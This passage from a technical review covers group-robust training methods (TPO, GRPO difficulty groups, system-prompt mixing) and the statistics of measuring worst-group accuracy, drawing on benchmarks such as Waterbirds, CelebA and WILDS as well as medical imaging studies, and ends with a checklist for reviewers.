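*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds protection against changes in prompts and preferences within groups. For prompts, it perturbs the model's internal representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss. For preferences, it allows a fraction ρ of the labels to flip. Flipping a label that the model predicts with a scaled margin m raises the DPO loss by exactly m, so allowing flips adds a penalty of ρm, which discourages overconfidence.

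Jian and Yang also limit how far the group weights can move from the training proportions. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of the training data and the limit is 0.2, the smaller group's weight cannot exceed 30%. This prevents collapse, but the method still compares raw group losses. They report that it matches or outperforms standard DPO and earlier robust versions. Their bound on the model's parameter error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from that group.

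### Difficulty groups in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that reach the right answer. Standard training gives every problem the same weight and the same number of attempts. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead sort problems into groups by the model's current success rate on them. A problem moves to another group when its recent success rate clearly crosses a boundary, so the groups change as the model improves.

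They propose two adversaries and test them separately. One raises the weight of groups with a high recent average loss. The other moves attempts to groups where the learning signal is noisier, while keeping the average number of attempts per problem fixed. In theory, the best number of attempts grows with the square root of the variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many.

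Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3-Base models on about 14,100 problems and measured pass@8, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. The table shows relative gains over standard training.

| Model size | Reweighting problems | Reallocating attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 9.0% | 9.2% |

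These gains are in overall performance on mathematics benchmarks, not in the worst group, so they do not show a reduction in disparity. The design also makes such a reduction hard to define. A problem leaves the hardest group once the model can solve it, so that group always consists of the problems the model still gets wrong. Panaganti and colleagues describe the result as an emergent curriculum, in which training moves on to harder problems as the model improves. Reallocating attempts worked about as well as reweighting, which also suggests that the benefit comes from more efficient training.

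The losses in this method are not a clear measure of difficulty either. Training scores each attempt by how much its reward differs from the average for the same problem, so the scores for a problem add up to zero. The loss is the negative average of these scores, adjusted for how much the model has changed since it made the attempts, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Before the model has changed from the version that made the attempts, this average is zero for easy and hard problems alike, so group losses differ only because of the penalty.

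To reduce disparities between areas of mathematics, a developer would need to define fixed groups, such as algebra and number theory, and measure accuracy separately for each.

### Choosing system prompts for the worst-served users

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before every user's question. In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the worst-group objective to choose among existing prompts, without training the model. They wrote the same medical and financial questions in many ways, varying features such as the language and how much the user seems to know. A language model then scored the answers for diluted information, completeness and usefulness, giving better answers lower scores.

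Xu and colleagues assign weights to 55 candidate prompts. If $L_{i,j}$ is the average score of prompt i on one combination j of group and measure, they choose the weights w to solve

$$\min_w \max_j \sum_i w_i L_{i,j}$$

while keeping the overall average within 0.5% of what the best single prompt achieves. This is a linear programme, so a standard solver finds the exact optimum for the measured scores.

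Mixing prompts can give the worst-off group a better average score than any single prompt can. Suppose one prompt scores 1 for the first group and 3 for the second, where lower is better, and another prompt does the reverse. Either prompt alone has a worst group score of 3, while using each half the time gives both groups an average of 2. But each user gets an answer that scores 1 or 3, so the mixture equalises the groups' averages without making every answer acceptable.

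Across five language models and both subjects, the method lowered the average score by 13.1% and the worst by 13.7%, compared with using no system prompt. The two fell by almost the same proportion, so most of this gain is a general improvement. The comparison with methods that select a single prompt is better evidence for the worst-group objective, because the mixture did better on the worst quarter of the combinations in all ten tests, with almost no change in the overall average.

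Xu and colleagues see a clear question of fairness only for the groups that seem to know little about medicine or finance, and treat the other variations mainly as tests of robustness. Their design avoids much of the problem with unequal floors, because every group asks the same underlying questions and each version is scored with the same checklist. However, the design does not make the three measures comparable with one another. If complete answers are harder to give than useful ones, completeness can determine the maximum for every group, and the chosen prompts will mostly improve completeness.

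## Checking that the worst group has really gained

Worst-group accuracy is harder to measure than average accuracy because it usually depends on the smallest groups in the test set. The group with the lowest score is also often one whose test examples happened to be difficult.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

An accuracy p measured on n examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, that is 4 percentage points. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups of this size, its lowest measured score will average about 76% and its highest about 84%, so sampling error alone will typically produce a gap of about 8 points. With 16 such groups, the lowest score averages about 73%. Comparing worst-group accuracy between studies with different numbers or sizes of groups can therefore be misleading, even if the models are identical.

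Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all six measures of disparity they examined exaggerate the differences between groups. For the variance of the group scores $Y_k$, they give the exact size of the error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

where K is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group k's score. The developer can estimate the last term and subtract it. Suppose four groups of 100 have accuracies of 76%, 79%, 82% and 84%. Their variance is 12.3 squared points, but sampling error alone would produce about 15.8. The 8-point gap is therefore no evidence of a real difference.

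Bootstrapping, a common way to get a confidence interval, repeatedly draws new test sets from the existing one, which adds a second round of sampling error to the first. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance in accuracy between groups never contained the true value of zero. Subtracting one round of error did not help, but subtracting both raised coverage to at least 99%. On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that an income classifier identified high earners at different rates by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

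### Intervals and sample sizes

For a single group's accuracy, the evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) uses the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It never goes below 0% or above 100%, and it works reasonably well for small groups. For 80 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. For 160 of the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, it runs from about 84% to 93%.

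With four groups, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses its true value is about 19%. Raising the confidence level for each group to 98.75% (z = 2.5) keeps that chance below 5%. If all the intervals contain their true values, the true worst-group accuracy lies between the lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. This range is safer to report than the interval for whichever group happened to score lowest.

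When a group's accuracy is 80%, estimating it to within 5 points requires about 250 examples from the group, to within 3 points about 680, and to within 2 points about 1,540.

Comparing two models takes fewer examples if both answer the same ones, because only the examples on which they differ matter. Suppose a new model corrects 20 of the old model's errors in a group of 200 but gets 10 other examples wrong. The gain is 5 points, with a standard error of

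$$\frac{\sqrt{20+10-10^2/200}}{200}\approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

Treating the two scores as independent would give about 4 points. With these rates of correction and new error, the developer needs about 460 examples for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than twice the number of blond men in CelebA's test set.

Worst-group accuracy also varies between training runs. Over five runs by Idrissi and colleagues, its standard deviation was 3.4 points for group DRO on Waterbirds and 7.7 points for Just Train Twice on CelebA. A developer should repeat the training and report this spread, but repetition does not remove the sampling error in a test set that all the runs share.

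### Groups too small to measure alone

Combining attributes quickly produces tiny groups. In the census data, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one member. *meval* lets the user set a minimum group size, which prevents false alarms, but Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups can further marginalise the people in them.

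At 80% accuracy, a group of 20 has a standard error of about 9 points. An alternative to scoring such a small group on its own is to borrow information from other groups. A statistical model can estimate how accuracy varies with each attribute across the whole test set, then combine that pattern with the group's own score. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates this way for groups with fewer than 25 observations. In *Model-based metrics* (2021), a related method often gave more accurate estimates and much narrower intervals than scoring each small group separately.

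If a model fails only on one particular combination of attributes, borrowing information from other groups pulls that group's estimate upwards and may hide the failure. *Model-based metrics* also cautions that the estimates for different groups become correlated, and that intervals with good theoretical coverage across many groups need more sophisticated estimators. These methods can help a developer decide where to collect more test data, but their estimates are weak evidence that a tiny group is safe.

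### Choosing the model

Most of the methods in earlier sections use group labels in the validation set to choose settings and a stopping point. Without those labels, the methods that Idrissi and colleagues compared lost between 10 and 24 points of mean worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, which uses group labels in the training set, then scored 8 points below average-loss training with a labelled validation set. If someone can label only one of the two sets, the validation set is therefore the better choice.

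Using group labels in training can make the choice of settings matter less. On CivilComments, the five best settings for sampling classes equally gave worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%, while the five best for sampling groups equally gave 71.4% to 72.0%.

Even a labelled validation set may be too small to measure worst-group accuracy precisely. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds has about 130 waterbirds on land. If Sagawa and colleagues had drawn its 1,199 images in the same proportions as the training set, it would have about 14, and the standard error at 80% accuracy would be 11 points instead of 3.5. Ordinary projects are more likely to have the smaller number, so results on Waterbirds overstate how well those projects could tune the same methods.

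Choosing the best of many models also selects for luck. If 50 equally good models had independent errors, the highest validation score would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.2 standard errors on average. The excess is smaller in practice, because the models share the same validation images and make many of the same mistakes. But the winning validation score is still too high, and only data not used to choose the model can give a fair estimate.

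Yang and colleagues found that, when no group labels exist, choosing the model by its accuracy on the worst class was surprisingly effective. Whether this works depends on how much the weak group lowers the accuracy of its class. Suppose a model gets 98% of waterbirds right on water but only 20% right on land. If half the waterbirds are on land, its accuracy on waterbirds is 59%, an obvious warning, but if only 5% are on land, it is 94%, and the failure is easy to miss.

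### Results on other datasets

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with changes that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras or users. In one of them, a model that classifies land use in satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, the worst region. Across the collection, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse under these changes, and existing methods designed to handle them did not close the gap.

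Some of the datasets test models on hospitals or cameras that were absent from training. Group DRO offers no guarantee for these because it prepares a model for new mixtures of the training groups. The satellite dataset involves both new mixtures and unseen conditions, since its test images show familiar regions in later years.

Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets for WILDS on which performance drops. They left out others, including one on Yelp reviews and one on recognising objects seen from cars, because the shifts did not cause an appreciable drop. WILDS therefore shows that large gaps occur in realistic data, but it does not show how common they are.

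In a broader comparison in 2023, Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. The datasets include images, text and medical records, and cover spurious correlations, rare attributes, rare classes and attributes that never occur in training. Existing algorithms helped with only some of these problems. A developer who does not know what is causing an accuracy gap therefore cannot assume that a method with a good average ranking will help.

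The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested much harder conditions, with only a handful of examples in each minority group in eight of its nine settings. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight settings and lifted the mean over all nine from 22% to 48%. Retraining the last layer reached 36%, but it had to reuse training examples, most of which the network already classified correctly.

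Individual results are less dependable. On one version of CelebA, the gain from 38.2% to 39.4% amounts to two more correct answers among 165 test photographs. On the dataset with watermarks, group DRO scored 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with labels from an automatic tool, even though only a fifth of the examples that the tool placed in one minority group belonged there. Unreliable model selection is a likelier explanation for this gap than harm from better labels, because one group has only two validation examples, and getting both right is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 34% and 100%.

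The highest mean, 63%, came from a method that generates altered training images and checks their labels. In these experiments, a network trained on balanced data checked the labels in place of a human expert. The network gave the method information that group DRO did not have, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

### Do the benchmarks measure spurious correlation?

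*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that benchmarks disagree about which methods are best. In the published results of Yang and colleagues, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts. Across methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

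They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Average-loss training must leave a gap between groups, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty must agree about the methods. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from a spurious correlation, they train the same network once on average loss and once with reweighting, and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the worst group's correct labels:

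$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst group's labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst group's labels}\mid\text{average-loss model})}$$

K is high if discouraging the shortcut makes the worst group much easier to classify. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation between label and background in Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

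By Bell and colleagues' tests, MultiNLI is not a valid benchmark for spurious correlations. This fits with Yang and colleagues classifying it as a case of attribute imbalance. But Bell and colleagues note that K is not comparable between image and text models, and they compared MultiNLI with only one other text dataset, CivilComments. The evidence against MultiNLI is therefore weaker than the evidence about the image datasets.

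Despite this criticism, group DRO did greatly improve worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, and for some developers that is all that matters. But the gain cannot show that group DRO made the model stop using a shortcut. Waterbirds is a good test of whether a method can overcome a known shortcut, but a poor guide to data in which the gap has another cause. For example, on Dollar Street, a dataset of household objects, models do worse on images from non-Western regions, yet K is low.

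Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for this rule, for group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and for resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

| Dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on closest benchmark |
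|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds (Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes) | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| CivilComments | 72.5 | 72.5 | – |
| Coloured digits | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |

The rule beat resampling on five of the eight datasets where it applied, but by small margins. It was about half a point worse on average because of its large loss on MetaShift. Trying several simple methods on the actual data is safer than relying on results from the most similar benchmark.

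### Evidence from medicine

Pfohl and colleagues found in 2022 that average-loss training was often hard to beat when predicting patients' outcomes from health records. Later image studies have had mixed results. On CheXpert, Bell and colleagues reached 75.1% worst-group accuracy with a class-balanced loss, compared with 71.8% for group DRO.

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used tissue images in which the hospital's staining colours correlated with cancer. In one version, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42% to 76% with the true group labels, but with automatic group labels it fell to 39%. On images of ovarian follicles, where a follicle's size is a natural shortcut for predicting its stage of development, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 67%. That test set has only about 150 images, so the size of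 the gain is uncertain.

A 2026 study by Johnny and colleagues shows how a worst-group score can mislead. They trained a model to detect COVID-19 in chest scans from four centres. The average score was 0.804 with a class-weighted loss and 0.835 with their version of group DRO, while the worst centre scored 0.489 with both. Each centre's score is the mean of two F1 scores, one for scans with COVID-19 and one for scans without. The worst centre's validation data contained no COVID-19 cases, so its F1 for that class was zero and its score could not exceed 0.5. A score of 0.489 corresponds to only two false alarms in 45 scans.

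Among the other three centres, the lowest score rose from 0.841 to 0.920. But focal loss, which gives more weight to poorly predicted examples and needs no group labels, also reached 0.920. The comparison with earlier systems is doubtful too, because one of them scored 0.512 at the centre without COVID-19 cases, and that figure must come from different data or a different calculation.

In the lung-disease task from the previous section, the training data included five scans from women with squamous cell carcinoma. The F1 score for this group ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 across the penalty strengths. Since the penalty as written has no effect on training, these results may be repeated runs of the same method. Johnny and colleagues highlight the setting that scored 0.64, which they chose using the same validation data on which they report results.

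Some patients are also harder to predict because doctors have less information about them. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, group patients by the tests they have had. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has additional tests, that group's minimum achievable loss is no higher than the other's, provided the model can ignore the extra tests. Patients with few tests can therefore have a higher minimum achievable loss, like the harder text topics in the previous section.

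Konti and colleagues also subtract a baseline from each group's loss. They estimate it by choosing a separate model for each group through cross-validation and measuring that model's loss on patients not used to choose it. They then lower the estimate, by a larger margin for smaller groups, so that an overestimate does not hide a group's need for training. On three medical datasets, their full system reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79%, but it also shares information between groups in a new way, so this figure does not measure the benefit of the subtraction alone. For patients whose loss is already near its minimum, an additional medical test may help more than a different training objective.

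### When a smaller gap helps nobody

A developer can close the gap between two groups by making the model worse for the group it served well. Philosophers call this levelling down. The levelling-down objection applies to any method judged by the difference between groups, as four hypothetical models show.

| Model | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
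|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 25 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 65 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| D | 90 | 78 | 12 | 78 |

Minimising the gap would mean choosing B or C, although neither is better than A for any group. D has the highest worst-group accuracy, and choosing it raises the minority's accuracy but lowers the majority's. Minimising the worst loss therefore differs from equalising losses, because it never raises the worst group's loss to narrow the gap.

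However, it does not rule out waste. A and B have the same worst-group accuracy, so that measure alone does not favour A over B. Among models whose worst-group accuracy is close to the best, a developer should choose the one with the highest average accuracy.

Group DRO can still lower accuracy for everyone. In principle, its exact solution cannot have a higher worst-group loss than the average-loss model, because that model is one of the candidates. If every group does worse on new data, the cause lies elsewhere:

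- The penalty or early stopping may be too strong, so the model underfits all groups.
- A group with wrong labels or little information may hold most of the weight without improving, while the others get worse.
- Heavy weights on small groups make training noisier. With equal group weights, the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds estimate the loss about as precisely as 650 equally weighted ones, if losses vary equally within each group.
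- The model may lower its highest loss by becoming less confident, without correcting any answers.

Lum and colleagues warn that when a measurement exaggerates a disparity, a developer who retrains the model to correct it will probably make the model less useful for every group.

To detect these problems, a developer should train an average-loss model with the same tuning effort and compare it with the robust model on the same test examples, group by group. If the robust model does worse on every group, the training losses help to locate the cause. A worst-group training loss higher than the average-loss model's suggests excessive regularisation or failed optimisation, unless the average-loss model has memorised its data. A lower training loss with a higher test loss suggests overfitting.

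Accuracy by group can also hide a loss of precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Yang and colleagues found a fundamental trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. If a model identifies 41% of CelebA's 180 blond men and wrongly labels 0.5% of its 7,535 other men as blond, about two-thirds of the men it labels blond are blond. If a second model identifies 88% of the blond men but mislabels 7% of the others, worst-group accuracy more than doubles, while precision for men falls to 23%. Such low precision may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not for diagnosing a disease whose treatment is dangerous.

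### A checklist for reviewers

1. Check that the groups match the suspected cause of the problem, and that each group's test data can produce a meaningful score.
2. Look for the number of test examples in every group, with an interval for each accuracy.
3. Ask how many groups, settings and training runs the developers tried, and whether the final test data played any part in their choices.
4. Find out who had group labels, and for which data. Compare only methods that had the same information.
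5. Require a well-tuned average-loss model and a simple balancing method as baselines.
6. Compare the old and new models on the same examples. Count the errors that the new model corrected and the ones it introduced.
7. Read the change in every group, including precision where false alarms matter. A smaller gap is not a gain if the worst group has not improved.
8. Look for a repeat of the result on data that resemble the intended use, including new sites or later years if the model will meet them.
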